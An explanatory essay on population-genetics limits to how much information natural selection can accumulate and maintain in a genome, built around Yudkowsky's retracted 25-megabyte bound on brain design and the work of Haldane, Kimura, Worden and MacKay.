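# How much design information natural selection can accumulate, and what that implies about the brain

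## Genomes, selection and what a bit of genetic information means

Organisms grow from instructions inherited in their DNA, and natural selection is the main process that made those instructions useful. Population genetics is the mathematical study of how genes spread and disappear, including how quickly selection can add to the instructions and how much of them can persist despite constant copying errors. Motoo Kimura (1961), in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, estimated how quickly selection adds genetic information, measured in bits.

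Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher and writer on AI risk, later took up the subject in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007). He argued that selection in mammals can support no more than about 25 megabytes of meaningful DNA, and concluded that the brain's core learning algorithms must fit within that limit. If so, general intelligence might have a rather short description. Whether the argument works depends partly on biology and partly on what counts as information, and people on both sides have shifted between meanings of the word.

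### Selection in a population of forty

DNA is a long chain of four kinds of chemical unit called bases, written A, C, G and T. The order of the bases carries the instructions. An organism's genome is its full set of DNA.

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, use a population small enough to picture. It has forty organisms, each with a single copy of its genome, and only one position in the genome matters. Two alleles, or alternative versions, exist at that position. Say that thirty-nine of the organisms have a C there and one has a G. Each generation, forty offspring replace their parents, and each offspring copies the allele of its parent unless a mutation, a copying error, switches it to the other one. In this model the error rate is 0.005 per copy, so a mutation turns up somewhere in the population about once in five generations.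 (The real rate in mammals is far lower, on the order of one error per hundred million bases per generation.)

Suppose first that the two alleles work equally well. Some organisms still leave several offspring and others none, by luck, so the number of Gs rises and falls from one generation to the next. This is genetic drift. Without further mutation, the G eventually either disappears or spreads to all forty organisms, which geneticists call fixation. A single G among forty has a one-in-forty chance of fixation by drift alone.

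If the G carries an advantage, organisms with it have higher fitness, meaning a higher expected number of offspring than the others. In the model, their fitness is 1.05 against 1 for the rest. Natural selection is the resulting tendency of the fitter allele to become more common. By the standard approximation, this 5% advantage raises the lone G's chance of fixation from one in forty to about one in ten, so a helpful new allele still vanishes about nine times in ten. In a population this small, selection biases a process that remains largely random.

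Most mutations that affect fitness lower it. Once the G has spread to everyone, the same 5% difference tends to remove each C that mutation reintroduces. Biologists call this purifying selection, and it continues as long as mutations occur.

Sexual reproduction can combine good alleles that arose in different organisms. Suppose that a second position also matters, and that an A there is better than the usual T. One organism has the good G, another has the good A, and none has both. If every offspring inherits its DNA from a single parent, the two lines of descent compete, and one good allele can spread only by crowding out the other, unless the same mutation occurs again in the line that lacks it. With sexual reproduction, an offspring can inherit the G from one parent and the A from the other. This reshuffling is called recombination. It works less freely between positions that lie close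 together on the DNA, which offspring tend to inherit as a block (linkage).

### Bits, and the size of the human genome

A bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely possibilities. Equivalently, as Yudkowsky puts it, one bit is the ability to eliminate half the possibilities. Choosing among four equally likely possibilities takes two halvings, or 2 bits, and choosing among sixty-four takes 6. In general, the number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of equally likely possibilities.

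Each position in DNA holds one of four bases, so recording it takes at most 2 bits. One copy of the human genome has about 3 billion bases, which take at most about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. People inherit two copies, one from each parent, but these are so similar that researchers usually count only one. Peck and Waxman (2025), in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, give a figure of about 700 megabytes and say it is typical of mammals, fish and flowering plants.

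The 750 megabytes is the genome's storage capacity. It includes both bases that selection put in place and bases that are there by accident, without distinguishing them, just as a disk has the same capacity whether it holds blueprints or random digits.

For example, a stretch of ten bases can store 20 bits, because there are 4<sup>10</sup>, or 1,048,576, possible sequences of that length. Suppose that three of the positions each require one particular base, and that selection has fixed the right base at all three. The other seven positions have no effect on fitness, so their 14 bits are noise left by mutation and drift. Selection has narrowed the possibilities from 1,048,576 sequences to the 16,384 that have the right three bases. This is a reduction by a factor of 64, so selection has supplied 6 of the 20 bits.

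Several published definitions also give 6 bits. Kimura took the negative logarithm of the probability that chance alone would produce the result, and a random ten-base sequence has the right three bases one time in 64. Mirmomeni, Punch and Adami (2014), in *Is information a selectable trait?*, start from the uncertainty about a random sequence, here 20 bits, and subtract the uncertainty that remains among sequences that work, here 14. They also point out that nobody can do this from a single sequence alone, because one string of ten bases doesn't show which three matter. Finding that out requires knowing which other sequences would work equally well.

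Hledík and colleagues explain the same idea by imagining that evolution is replayed. If a second population evolved under identical conditions, the three important bases would be the same, but the other seven would probably differ. A genome holds less selected information the more it could have turned out differently. Their general definition measures how far selection shifts the probability of each outcome from what mutation and drift alone would give, and it also covers cases where selection is only partly effective.

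Such cases are common. If a fourth position in the ten-base stretch works equally well with an A or a G but fails with a C or a T, selection there halves the possibilities and adds 1 bit instead of 2. In the population of forty, neither allele stays fixed permanently, because mutation keeps bringing back the worse allele and drift sometimes spreads it. On the usual approximation, a randomly chosen organism has the better allele about 87% of the time over the long run, compared with 50% without selection. That bias amounts to about 0.44 bits of information, whereas selection that always produced the better of the two alleles would supply 1 bit.

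### Four quantities under one name

"How much information can evolution produce?" can mean at least four things:

- The rate of gain is the number of bits of selected information that a population adds per generation.
- Maintained information is the number of bits that selection can preserve in the genome against continuing mutation.
- The number of functional bases is a count of the positions at which at least some changes lower the organism's fitness.
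- The length of the shortest program that would print out the genome is what computer scientists call its Kolmogorov complexity.

The rate at which a population gains genetic information is different from the amount it can maintain. The amount reaches a ceiling when mutation destroys as much information each generation as selection restores. One population might gain information quickly and soon reach its ceiling, while another with a higher ceiling might gain slowly for a billion years. Yudkowsky's post claims that a mammalian population can gain at most 1 bit per generation, and that selection can protect at most about 100 million bases from copying errors. The 25 megabytes come from the second limit, at 2 bits per base.

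Readers soon confused the two claims. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, commenting under the post, at first took the 25 megabytes for a total accumulated over the generations at the slow rate of gain, and objected that the conclusion did not follow. On rereading, he withdrew that interpretation, because the ceiling does not depend on the number of generations since life began. The two claims are still linked, because Yudkowsky used the speed limit to calculate the ceiling. According to the summary of the exchange on LessWrong, an online forum, the argument combines about 1 bit of selection per generation with an error rate of one in a hundred million per base, and concludes that selection can sustain about 100 million bases. If the 1-bit figure is wrong, this calculation fails, although there may still be a ceiling at a different level.

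Aaronson's first objection is still useful because it shows how the number of functional bases can differ from the amount of information that selection supplied. A programmer might write software in which many bits appear at random, many others follow mechanically from earlier ones, and the programmer may correct at most K bits by choice. In one sense, the finished program holds K bits of deliberate design. Yet an engineer who examined it might find that far more than K bits, possibly all of them, have a function, because the random bits and the chosen ones depend on each other.

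Peck and Waxman describe a model in which this happens, the NK model, which Stuart Kauffman and colleagues developed in the late 1980s. Every member of the population starts with the same random genome, beneficial mutations arise and spread one at a time, and evolution stops when no single change would help. How far it gets depends on epistasis, the interaction between genes or sites that makes the effect of one allele depend on others. With no epistasis, each position has a best base regardless of the rest of the genome, and selection eventually finds all of them. About three quarters of the positions have to change, since a random base is right one time in four. With maximum epistasis, every position affects the value of every other, and evolution stops almost immediately. For a genome of L bases, the expected number of beneficial changes is then roughly the natural logarithm of 3L − 1,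 which is about 17 for a bacterium-sized genome of 5 million bases.

When the process stops, a change at any of the 5 million positions lowers fitness, so every base is functional and, at 2 bits each, the count is 10 million bits. But selection has altered only about one base in 300,000, and the rest are still the original random sequence. Maximal epistasis is an extreme assumption that no one proposes for real organisms. Some epistasis is everywhere in biology, though, so we cannot simply double the number of functional bases and report the result as bits of selected information. Peck and Waxman do this calculation for humans, getting 49 megabytes if at least 7% of the genome is under purifying selection, and call the procedure naive.

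Redundancy in the genetic code is another reason the number of bases doesn't give the number of bits. Cells read protein-coding DNA three bases at a time, and the 64 possible triplets stand for only twenty amino acids and a stop signal, so some changes leave the protein unchanged. Partly for this reason, Hledík and colleagues expect regions under detectable selection to hold less than 2 bits per base. But they also note that selection too weak to detect at any one position can still bias a great many positions slightly. These biases add up, and a count of visibly functional bases would miss the information they hold.

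The length of the shortest program that prints a genome, called its Kolmogorov complexity, tracks what selection does even less closely. A billion random bases can't be compressed, so the program that prints them must be about 2 billion bits long, even though selection contributed nothing. Conversely, when a working gene is duplicated and both copies are useful, the number of functional bases doubles, but the program needs little more than an instruction to repeat a passage and a list of any later differences. Yudkowsky accepted this point in the comments and replied that the 25-megabyte ceiling counts meaningful bases, not Kolmogorov complexity, because every copy of a gene is exposed to its own copying errors. Kolmogorov complexity is also hard to use in practice because, as Peck and Waxman note, no general method for calculating it can exist.

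The length of the program also depends on what it has to print. Specifying the exact ten-base sequence from the earlier example takes 20 bits, but specifying some sequence that works just as well takes only 6, since the other seven bases can be anything. An argument about how short a description of the brain could be presumably concerns the smaller number, because the description doesn't need to reproduce accidental details.

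### One genome or a whole population

Selection changes how common each allele is in a population, but an organism develops from one genome, which leaves the question of where the information is.

In *Selective Breeding analysed as a Communication Channel*, the computer scientist Chris Watkins separates the effects of selection from those of drift with a story about a prisoner. Alice, a geneticist, wants to send Bob a message from her cell, and can do so only by catching wild fruit flies and breeding them selectively. On an agreed day she releases the last generation. Bob catches a single fly, sequences its genome and decodes the message. The amount of information Alice can send measures how much selection can put into a genome, and excludes the effects of drift because she does not control them.

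The restriction to one fly is essential. If Bob could catch many flies, Alice could write her message in a single generation, using the proportions of different alleles across the flies. Each fly would then hold only a tiny part of the message. Watkins excludes such "population codes", reasoning that the information for building a member of a species has to be present in each member.

The gap between the two measures can be very large. In the example of forty organisms, suppose selection reliably holds the number with a G at exactly twenty-four, and that without selection every number from zero to forty would have been equally likely. Selection has then picked out one of forty-one possibilities, which is about 5.4 bits of information about the population. But a single organism drawn from that population has a G with probability 60% instead of 50%, and that bias is only about 0.03 bits. A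 thousand independent positions with the same bias would give one genome about 29 bits. About 600 of those positions would have the better allele, but they don't amount to 600 bits, because about 500 would have had it without selection.

Hledík and colleagues prove that the information in a single genome can equal but never exceed the information in the state of the population. The two are nearly equal when mutation is rare and most positions are uniform across the population, and they differ more when there is a lot of variation for selection to shape. An upper limit on the information selection can accumulate in a population is therefore also an upper limit on what it can accumulate in one genome. But a calculation showing that a population's allele frequencies gain many bits in a generation does not show that any one organism's genome, or the brain that grows from it, is better specified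 by the same amount.

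## The argument from slow selection to a small brain design

On 3 November 2007, Yudkowsky claimed that humans can do things that natural selection probably couldn't do in the lifetime of the universe. One possible objection is that selection has had about 3.85 billion years, which might make up for how slow and clumsy it is. Yudkowsky replied the next day, in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, that more time doesn't help once copying errors destroy information as fast as selection supplies it.

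### From litter sizes to learning algorithms

The argument has five steps:

1. Selection supplies a mammal population with about 1 bit of information per generation.
2. Every functional base needs its own share of that selection, and about the same share whether the base matters a lot or a little.
3. Copying errors occur at a rate of about one per 100 million bases per generation.
4. Selection can therefore keep about 100 million functional bases intact, which at 2 bits each make 25 megabytes.
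5. The brain's core learning algorithms come from the genome, so they must fit into 25 megabytes as well.

The post itself stops at the 25 megabytes. The claim about the brain comes from one of Yudkowsky's comments underneath it.

Yudkowsky based the 1 bit on the number of children per couple. If two parents have sixteen children on average and the population stays the same size, only two of the sixteen go on to reproduce. That is one in eight, or three halvings, so selection supplies 3 bits. With four children per couple, it would supply 1 bit. Many mammals have more than four, but selection doesn't perfectly pick out the fittest, so he settled on 1 bit as a rough figure.

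All the genes in the population have to share this bit. If one allele gives its carriers 50% more offspring and another gives 1% more, an organism with only the first will very often out-reproduce an organism with only the second. The weaker allele then becomes less common even though it is useful.

Yudkowsky took this way of counting from Robert Worden's paper *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, and believed the idea went back to Kimura. According to the critical essay *No Speed Limit For Evolution*, Worden's limit is a few bits per generation and grows only with the logarithm of the selection pressure, so bigger families don't raise it much.

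The claim that every functional base needs an equal share of selection rests on a well-known principle, "one mutation, one death". A mutation so harmful that it kills the embryo leaves the population at once, with one death. A mutation that gives its carriers a one in 10,000 chance of dying can spread to about 10,000 of them before it kills one. Over the long run, harmful mutations have to leave the population as fast as they enter it, and in both cases removing a mutation takes one death, counting a failure to reproduce as a death. One corollary, given in the summary of the discussion on LessWrong, is that if someone invents glasses, making bad eyesight less dangerous, more people will end up with it, until it does as much total harm as before.

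The ceiling comes from comparing new errors with deaths. A genome with 100 million functional bases picks up about one harmful error each time a parent passes it on. One bit of selection means one death for every survivor, so errors and deaths roughly balance. (Strictly, if four children have one new error each, there are four errors but only two deaths, but Yudkowsky meant the figure only roughly.) With ten times as many functional bases, each child would have ten new errors, and there would be far too few deaths to remove them. This reasoning assumes that each death removes only about one error. Yudkowsky stated that assumption almost in passing, and the argument failed because it was wrong.

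Yudkowsky later stressed that the 25-megabyte calculation was his own, but he credited the general idea of a ceiling to the evolutionary biologist George Williams, author of *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966). Williams thought that most species had reached their ceiling long ago and had since swapped old adaptations for new ones without adding to the total. Yudkowsky guessed that reaching the ceiling took no more than 100 million generations from the start of multicellular life. This is at least consistent with the rest of the argument, since 100 million generations at 1 bit each would supply half of the 200 million bits that the ceiling allows.

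If the ceiling is right, only about one base in thirty of the human genome can be functional. Yudkowsky concluded that nearly all the DNA that looks like junk is junk. He took the Human Genome Project's estimate of 20,000 to 25,000 protein-coding genes as confirmation, because that many genes and their regulatory DNA would fit easily into 100 million bases. But they would fit even more easily under a ceiling ten times higher, so the gene count is only weak evidence for this one.

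Yudkowsky granted that the brain's billions of neurons all have a function and that experience adds further complexity, but he still applied the limit to the core learning algorithms. Even without population genetics, the brain's inborn design is limited by the genome's storage capacity of 750 megabytes. The argument from selection lowers that limit by a factor of thirty, to 25 megabytes. Since those 25 megabytes also have to specify the rest of the body, the part specific to the brain would presumably be smaller still.

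### The simulation that disagreed

Some readers immediately doubted the way deaths were counted. A commenter named Fly imagined two stags, one with many good alleles and the other with many bad ones. If only the first mates, a single "death" removes many bad alleles. Yudkowsky granted that such effects might raise the limit by a significant factor, but pointed out that the true amount could still be less than 25 megabytes, which was an upper bound.

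Another reader brought up a paper by the physicist David MacKay, which found that sexual populations can gain information much faster than 1 bit per generation. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, illustrated the result with two parents who each have 100 good genes and 100 bad ones. After reshuffling, two of their four children have 110 good genes and the other two have 90. If the two with 90 leave no offspring, the family loses 10 bad genes in one generation instead of 1.

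Yudkowsky objected that slightly better odds at many genes don't amount to that many bits. Wei Dai agreed but posed a puzzle about an exam. Alice has to answer a hundred true-or-false questions and knows nothing about the subject. Bob has stolen the answer key but can send her only 1 bit. If he sends the answer to one question, her expected score rises from 50 to 50.5. If he instead tells her whether more of the answers are "true" or "false", and she gives that answer to every question, her expected score rises to about 54. In the same way, a population could gain many good genes per generation without gaining nearly as many bits, and it was not obvious whether the gain in good genes or the gain in bits has to keep up with copying errors.

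MacKay's reasoning bothered Yudkowsky enough that he wrote a program to test it. In the program, each pair of parents had four children and the better half of the population survived, which he counts as 1 bit of selection. With an error probability of 0.1, he expected the population to keep 10 good sites, but it kept about 20. Wei Dai rewrote the program to run faster and found a much larger gap at lower error probabilities. In a run with 1,000 organisms, 1,000 sites and an error probability of 0.005, the original formula allows for 200 good sites, but the population kept about 947.

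In a simulation, Wei Dai found that the number of sites a population could keep rose with the inverse square of the error rate, instead of the plain inverse, because organisms with many errors die first and take all of those errors with them. At the mammalian error rate, an inverse-square law would put the ceiling at around 10<sup>16</sup> bases, millions of times more than the human genome contains. The result was enough to invalidate the calculation, but this figure is not an estimate of the real ceiling, because the program ranked organisms perfectly by their number of good sites, which nature does not do.

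In a warning at the top of the post and an addendum at the end, Yudkowsky withdrew the 25-megabyte calculation and suggested that people cite only Williams's arguments and the gene count. He kept the idea of a limit, writing that if all 3 billion bases could be meaningful, it was unclear why the genome had so few genes. He also argued that species do not visibly gain thousands of bits per generation, and that there is no reason to think a dog is more complex than a dinosaur.

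I don't think these reasons carry much weight on their own, and readers had answers to them at the time.

A commenter pointed out that the body uses the protein collagen in skin, tendons, ligaments and muscles, and needs regulatory DNA to direct each use, so a genome with few genes can still contain a lot of functional DNA. Wei Dai suggested that species may gain information slowly because helpful mutations are rare, in which case we couldn't infer from the slow rate how much information selection can maintain.

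The later summary on LessWrong takes the same position as the addendum. It traces the idea of a limit through Ronald Fisher, Kimura and Williams, and leaves open whether Worden made a mistake or relied on extra assumptions. It concludes that evolutionary biologists still believe in speed limits and complexity bounds, but not in a 25-megabyte bound derived in Yudkowsky's way. That may be a fair report of expert opinion, but it doesn't imply a small brain design, because a bound of unknown size could be higher than the 750 megabytes that the genome can store.

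### Aaronson's loophole and his two lessons

Once Aaronson saw that the argument was about copying errors and not elapsed generations, he called it much stronger. He then looked for a loophole and found one in error-correcting codes, which add redundant symbols to a message so that the receiver can detect and undo errors. John von Neumann had shown in the 1950s that a computer of any size can work reliably with unreliable parts, as long as the parts fail rarely enough. A genome with such a code could in principle keep any amount of information at the actual error rate.

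Aaronson doubted that real genomes work this way. Changes to a single base can have terrible effects, and a code that undid every mutation would also undo the helpful ones. Yudkowsky agreed that evolution had never produced such a code.

Other readers objected that most mutations are neutral or mild, so a species can live with them. Aaronson answered with a toy model. Take a long string of bits that should all be 0. At each step, selection may reset one wrong bit, and then two randomly chosen bits flip. Even with the best choice of resets, about a quarter of the string ends up wrong, compared with half under pure noise. If only one bit flipped per step, the string could stay almost perfect. So there is little middle ground between an error rate that selection can handle and one that ruins much of the message. But the number of errors selection can fix per generation is an assumption of the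 model, and the simulation later called it into question.

Aaronson thought that the argument, if right, supported one of two conclusions. One was that digital computers should surpass billions of years of evolution more easily than one might think, because engineers have error correction and can avoid a handicap that evolution worked under. The other was that 25 megabytes is enough for pretty much anything, in which case evolution wasn't handicapped much. Yudkowsky joked in reply that his working in artificial intelligence was "an amazing and completely unrelated coincidence".

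Both lessons depend on the ceiling that Yudkowsky soon withdrew. Another commenter raised a separate difficulty, that the "interpreter" of the DNA (the cellular machinery that reads and copies it) might be more complicated than the genome itself. Aaronson also noted that, if the argument is right, no organism should have more than 25 megabytes of functional DNA.

### Later uses in writing about AI

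The idea of a limit lasted longer than the specific number attached to it, mostly as a background assumption. A year later, during a debate with the economist Robin Hanson about how fast AI might improve itself, Yudkowsky (2008) called Williams's ceiling a good principle in *Observing Optimization* and admitted to mistakes in his own attempt to describe the theory. He now expected sexual reproduction to raise the ceiling and speed up the replacement of old adaptations. He used the ceiling as a reason to doubt that evolution makes steady progress, and borrowed Williams's example of the liver fluke. This "simple" parasite takes on a series of different bodies as it passes through a snail, a blade of grass and a sheep, so it isn't clear by what measure a mammal is more advanced.

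By December 2008, Yudkowsky no longer treated the 1-bit figure as settled. He conceded more that month in the comments under *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, his post about attempts to build AI without understanding intelligence. The post doesn't use the limit, but a commenter named Jeff complained that Yudkowsky kept underestimating evolution by applying a result for asexual populations to sexual ones. Yudkowsky replied that he could accept that eliminating half the population applies more than 1 bit of selection, because the halves are not random. He still accepted "one mutation, one death", but gave up the converse, that one death removes only one mutation. He had yet to reconcile MacKay with Worden and Kimura, and had the problem marked as "pending". He added that his view that evolution is slow came from the length of Earth's history, not from a calculation.

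Phil Goetz's *Information theory and FOOM* reaches a related conclusion without any such limit. (FOOM is slang for an AI improving itself explosively fast.) Goetz cited estimates that about 64% of protein domains, the modules that make up proteins, evolved before complex cells split from bacteria-like ones about 2 billion years ago. He argued that most genetic information is therefore very old, and that small later additions brought large gains in intelligence. By his account, 51% of the information in human DNA could build a bacterium at best, and 95 to 99% could build a chimpanzee. The argument depends on his assumption that protein sequences hold almost all the information in a genome. A commenter objected that much of that information may lie in which proteins an organism makes and when. If so, Goetz's measure would miss much of what distinguishes a brain from a bacterium.

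Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, mentions the limit in only one sentence of his discussion of human evolution, noting that there are mathematical limits on total selection within a species. He argues that selection is slow because of how individual mutations spread, and this argument doesn't require the 1-bit limit. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction *s* has a chance of about 2*s* of spreading to everyone, and in a population of *N* this takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations. For a 3% advantage in a population of 500,000, that means a 6% chance and about 875 generations. If an allele helps only in the presence of another, selection can do little to spread it until the other is common, so complicated machinery has to evolve piece by piece. Yudkowsky thought this helps explain why human brains look so much like scaled-up chimpanzee brains.

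In the same work, Yudkowsky drew a different bound from evolution, on the sophistication of the designer rather than the size of the design. Mutation, recombination and selection produced human intelligence without foresight, so designing such a mind can't, in principle, require a very sophisticated designer. But a simple process can produce a very large design if it runs for long enough, and he cited an estimate that evolution went through 10<sup>30</sup> to 10<sup>40</sup> organisms before it reached humans. His point would hold even if the brain's innate design filled the whole genome.

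In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope used the slowness of evolution to argue against analogies between evolution and AI training. Comparing only speed, Pope estimated that culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution, even if only one ten-thousandth of what each generation learns becomes a lasting part of culture.

### Premises left to test

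With the 25-megabyte calculation gone, the remaining claims don't all stand or fall together. A low count of functional bases in real genomes would support a small innate design whatever the theory says about ceilings. A low rate of gain would not do so by itself, because slow gains can add up over billions of years. The claims are:

1. A mammal population gains only about 1 bit of selected information per generation, even with sexual reproduction.
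2. In real populations, where luck decides many deaths and many mutations do only slight harm, selection removes little more than one error per death.
3. The resulting ceiling on maintained information lies well below the genome's storage capacity of 750 megabytes.
4. The human genome has few enough functional bases to fit under such a ceiling.
5. The information in those bases limits the innate design of the brain, even though development uses the same instructions many times over.
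6. A small innate design would mean that general intelligence has a short description.

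## The case for about one bit per generation

The idea that selection works slowly comes from population genetics, where it began as a concern about how many deaths selection requires. An allele spreads under selection only if organisms without it leave fewer offspring, and a species can produce only enough offspring to make up for limited losses. In 1957, the British geneticist J.B.S. Haldane estimated the number of deaths needed for an allele to spread, in an essay reprinted in *Selected Genetic Papers of J.B.S. Haldane* (1990). Later researchers converted his estimate into bits of information.

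### Haldane's cost of selection

Haldane's example was the peppered moth. When industrial smoke blackened English tree trunks, birds could easily see the usual pale moths, and a gene for dark wings spread. The birds could halve the share of the conspicuous form in a single day. A species can survive selection this strong on one trait. But Haldane calculated that if ten other traits had come under equally strong selection at the same time, only one in 1,024 of the original type would have survived, and the species would presumably have died out. It could have survived ten such episodes if they had happened in different centuries.

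Kimura and Crow (1969), in *Natural selection and gene substitution*, give a short derivation of what one replacement costs, for organisms with a single copy of the genome. Let *p* be the frequency of the better allele, and suppose that the worse allele lowers survival by a fraction *s*. Organisms with the worse allele make up 1 − *p* of the population, so in each generation selection kills a fraction *s*(1 − *p*) of the population, on top of the deaths that strike both types equally. Meanwhile the better allele's frequency rises by about *sp*(1 − *p*). Dividing the deaths by the rise shows that each small step d*p* costs d*p*/*p*. Adding up the steps from the starting frequency *p*<sub>0</sub> to 1 gives

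cost = ln(1/*p*<sub>0</sub>),

where ln is the natural logarithm and the unit is one population's worth of deaths. The strength of selection has cancelled out. Strong selection kills many organisms for a few generations and weak selection kills a few for many generations, but the total is the same. An allele that starts at one in 10,000 costs 9.2 times the population size, and 8.5 of that falls due before the allele has reached half the population.

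In species with two copies of the genome, a rare allele is nearly always paired with the common one. If the common allele hides the rare one's effect, selection has little to act on, and more selective deaths are needed for the rare allele to replace the common one. Haldane's estimates of the total range from about 10 times the population size, for a fully dominant allele that starts at a frequency of one in 20,000, to about 105 times, for a fully recessive one that starts at one in 100. He took 30 times as a representative value.

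The rate then depends on how many selective deaths a species can withstand in each generation. If selection can remove a tenth of the population per generation, a replacement that requires deaths equal to 30 times the population takes 300 generations' worth of deaths. Several replacements may overlap, but on average one finishes every 300 generations. Haldane calculated that at one replacement every 43 generations, the species would have half the reproductive capacity it would have once selection had finished. At one every 7.5 generations it would have 2%, which he thought hardly compatible with survival.

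Two species that differ at 1,000 places would then need at least 300,000 generations to diverge. Haldane thought this agreed satisfactorily with fossil evidence that a new mammal species takes about 500,000 years to form. The agreement is loose because the 1,000 was a guess and the figures match only for animals that breed before they are two. The 10% selection intensity was also much less certain than the 30. One of the few measurements Haldane had came from a study of London babies. Of all the babies, 95.5% survived birth and the first month, compared with 98.5% of those with the best birth weight, which is a selection intensity of only 3%. He wrote that his conclusions would probably need "drastic revision".

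In Haldane's scheme, selecting several genes at once takes as many deaths as selecting them one at a time. He imagined 10<sup>12</sup> bacteria in which three useful mutations each have a frequency of one in 10,000. One bacterium might carry all three, and its descendants could take over quickly. But it starts at a frequency of one in 10<sup>12</sup>, whose logarithm is three times that of one in 10,000, so the total number of deaths is the same as for three separate selections.

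The mathematician William Feller objected that far fewer organisms may die than Haldane calculated, because population size changes during a replacement. Kimura and Crow answered that Haldane's cost concerns proportions, and that it makes sense for a population of roughly constant size. They also explained that, contrary to a common misreading, a population with too little fertility to sustain a given rate of replacement doesn't have to shrink. It may only replace its alleles more slowly, though it could eventually lose out to a competitor that evolves faster.

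### From deaths to bits

Motoo Kimura had made the conversion in 1961. The chance that an allele with no effect on fitness spreads to the whole population by drift equals its current frequency, as with the lone G among forty organisms. If selection spreads an allele that started at frequency *p*<sub>0</sub>, it has produced an outcome that drift would have produced with probability *p*<sub>0</sub>, and on Kimura's definition this is log<sub>2</sub>(1/*p*<sub>0</sub>) bits. Haldane's cost is the same quantity with a natural logarithm, ln(1/*p*<sub>0</sub>). So selection gains 1/ln 2, or about 1.44, bits for each population's worth of selective deaths.

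In *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, Kimura put the substitution load, the fitness a population loses as selection replaces old gene variants with new ones, at 0.199 per generation. He derived this figure from the principle that evolution minimises the total loss of fitness from genetic causes. A load of 0.199 corresponds to 0.29 bits per generation. At that rate, he estimated, animals have gained on the order of 100 million bits in the 500 million years since the start of the Cambrian. That is 12.5 megabytes, half of Yudkowsky's ceiling, although Kimura was estimating how much information had accumulated and Yudkowsky how much selection could maintain.

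Haldane's own figures give a still lower rate. An allele that spreads from a frequency of one in 20,000 to the whole population adds 14.3 bits, so one such replacement every 300 generations adds about 0.05 bits per generation. For the rate to reach 1 bit, a replacement would have to finish about every 14 generations. Haldane estimated that each replacement requires selective deaths totalling about 30 times the population size, so at that pace the average organism would leave only about an eighth as many surviving offspring as the best type.

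Kimura's 100 million bits don't measure how much design the genome holds, though, because they depend on how rare each new allele was when selection began, which the finished genome doesn't record. A single base can store at most 2 bits, yet replacing one may count as 14.3. If each replacement counted as 14.3 bits, 100 million bits would amount to about 7 million replacements. If each of these changed a single base, together they would specify at most 14 million bits of sequence, or less than 2 megabytes.

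Robert Worden counted bits in an organism's observable traits, its phenotype, rather than in its DNA. *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (2022), a postscript to his 1995 paper of the same name, describes what he called genetic information in the phenotype. This quantity measures how narrowly the members of a species cluster on each trait, and it is meaningful only as a comparison. If half of species A have blue eyes and half have brown, while all of species B have blue, B has 1 bit more than A. If weights spread 10 kilograms either side of 50 in A, but only 5 kilograms either side in B, B again has 1 bit more.

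Worden's theorem limits how fast this quantity can grow. Each halving of the offspring can settle at most one choice between two equally common alternatives, so in Yudkowsky's example of 16 children and 2 survivors, the species gains at most 3 bits per generation. With *N* offspring per pair, the limit is log<sub>2</sub>(*N*/2), so doubling the offspring from 16 to 32 adds only 1 bit. This limit covers all traits together, and Worden expected the brain's part to be less than 1 bit.

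The limit applies to long-run averages. If a single gene had switched off eye development in moles while the other instructions for eyes survived, a mole's descendants could recover a whole complex organ within a few generations. Bits from different traits also add up only if the traits vary independently. If every blue-eyed animal is tall and every brown-eyed one is short, removing the brown-eyed half settles both traits, and adding 1 bit for each would count one choice twice.

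Most of the 1995 paper is an attempt to extend the limit to sexual reproduction and to finite, uneven populations. Worden concedes that the mathematics was not rigorous and that he might have overlooked a complication, though he expected any effect to be small. MacKay's calculation differs from Worden's on sexual reproduction.

### Does losing half the offspring supply one bit?

Selection can supply at most 1 bit of information each time half the offspring die, and it reaches that maximum only if every death removes a worse allele. For example, it supplies exactly 1 bit when two alleles at a site are equally common and everything with the worse one dies. It supplies nothing when a flood kills half the offspring at random. Most cases lie in between. If half the offspring die and the better allele rises from 50% to 60% among the survivors, a single genome gains about 0.03 bits.

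This limit is a firm maximum for organisms that reproduce without sex. Suppose that each has two offspring, of which one survives on average. If none had died, the population after *t* generations would be 2<sup>*t*</sup> times as large, and the real survivors are a subset of that imaginary population. Over many repetitions, selection can therefore make a genome's share of the population at most 2<sup>*t*</sup> times what it would have been under mutation alone. A factor of 2<sup>*t*</sup> is *t* bits, or 1 bit per generation. This holds regardless of how the genes interact or how selection ranks the offspring. With eight offspring per survivor, the maximum is 3 bits per generation, the same as in Worden's example.

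This limit applies to the information in one genome. In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, Yudkowsky applied it to the whole gene pool, but the limit on a genome does not imply one on the pool. Specifying which 500 of 1,000 offspring survive takes about 995 bits, so the state of a population can reflect far more than one binary choice per generation. This error does not affect the conclusion about brain design in the asexual case, because that depends on the information in a single genome.

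The counting argument also depends on each organism having a single line of ancestors. The proof does not apply to organisms with two parents, because each inherits from many survivors at once and its genome may be one that no single line would have produced.

### MacKay's population without sex

A population may accumulate information much more slowly than an upper limit allows. David MacKay calculated the actual rate in a simple model. Each genome is a row of sites, each either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good sites. Each organism has two offspring, mutations flip some of the offspring's sites, and the fitter half of all the offspring become the next parents.

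In a genome of 10,000 sites, 7,500 of them good, three quarters of mutations spoil a good site and one quarter repair a bad one. If each offspring has one new mutation on average, the average offspring has 0.5 fewer good sites than its parent.

The same mutations create the differences among offspring that selection needs. These add to the differences already present among the parents, and the standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) settles at about 1.25 good sites. In a bell-shaped distribution, the better half averages 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, so keeping only that half raises the average by 1 good site. After subtracting the half site lost to mutation, the population gains half a good site per generation.

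More mutation would give selection more to work with, but the damage grows in proportion to the number of mutations, while the spread grows only with its square root:

| Mutations per offspring | Change from mutation | Change from selection | Net change in good sites |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | −0.125 | +0.5 | +0.375 |
| 1 | −0.5 | +1 | +0.5 |
| 4 | −2 | +2 | 0 |
| 16 | −8 | +4 | −4 |

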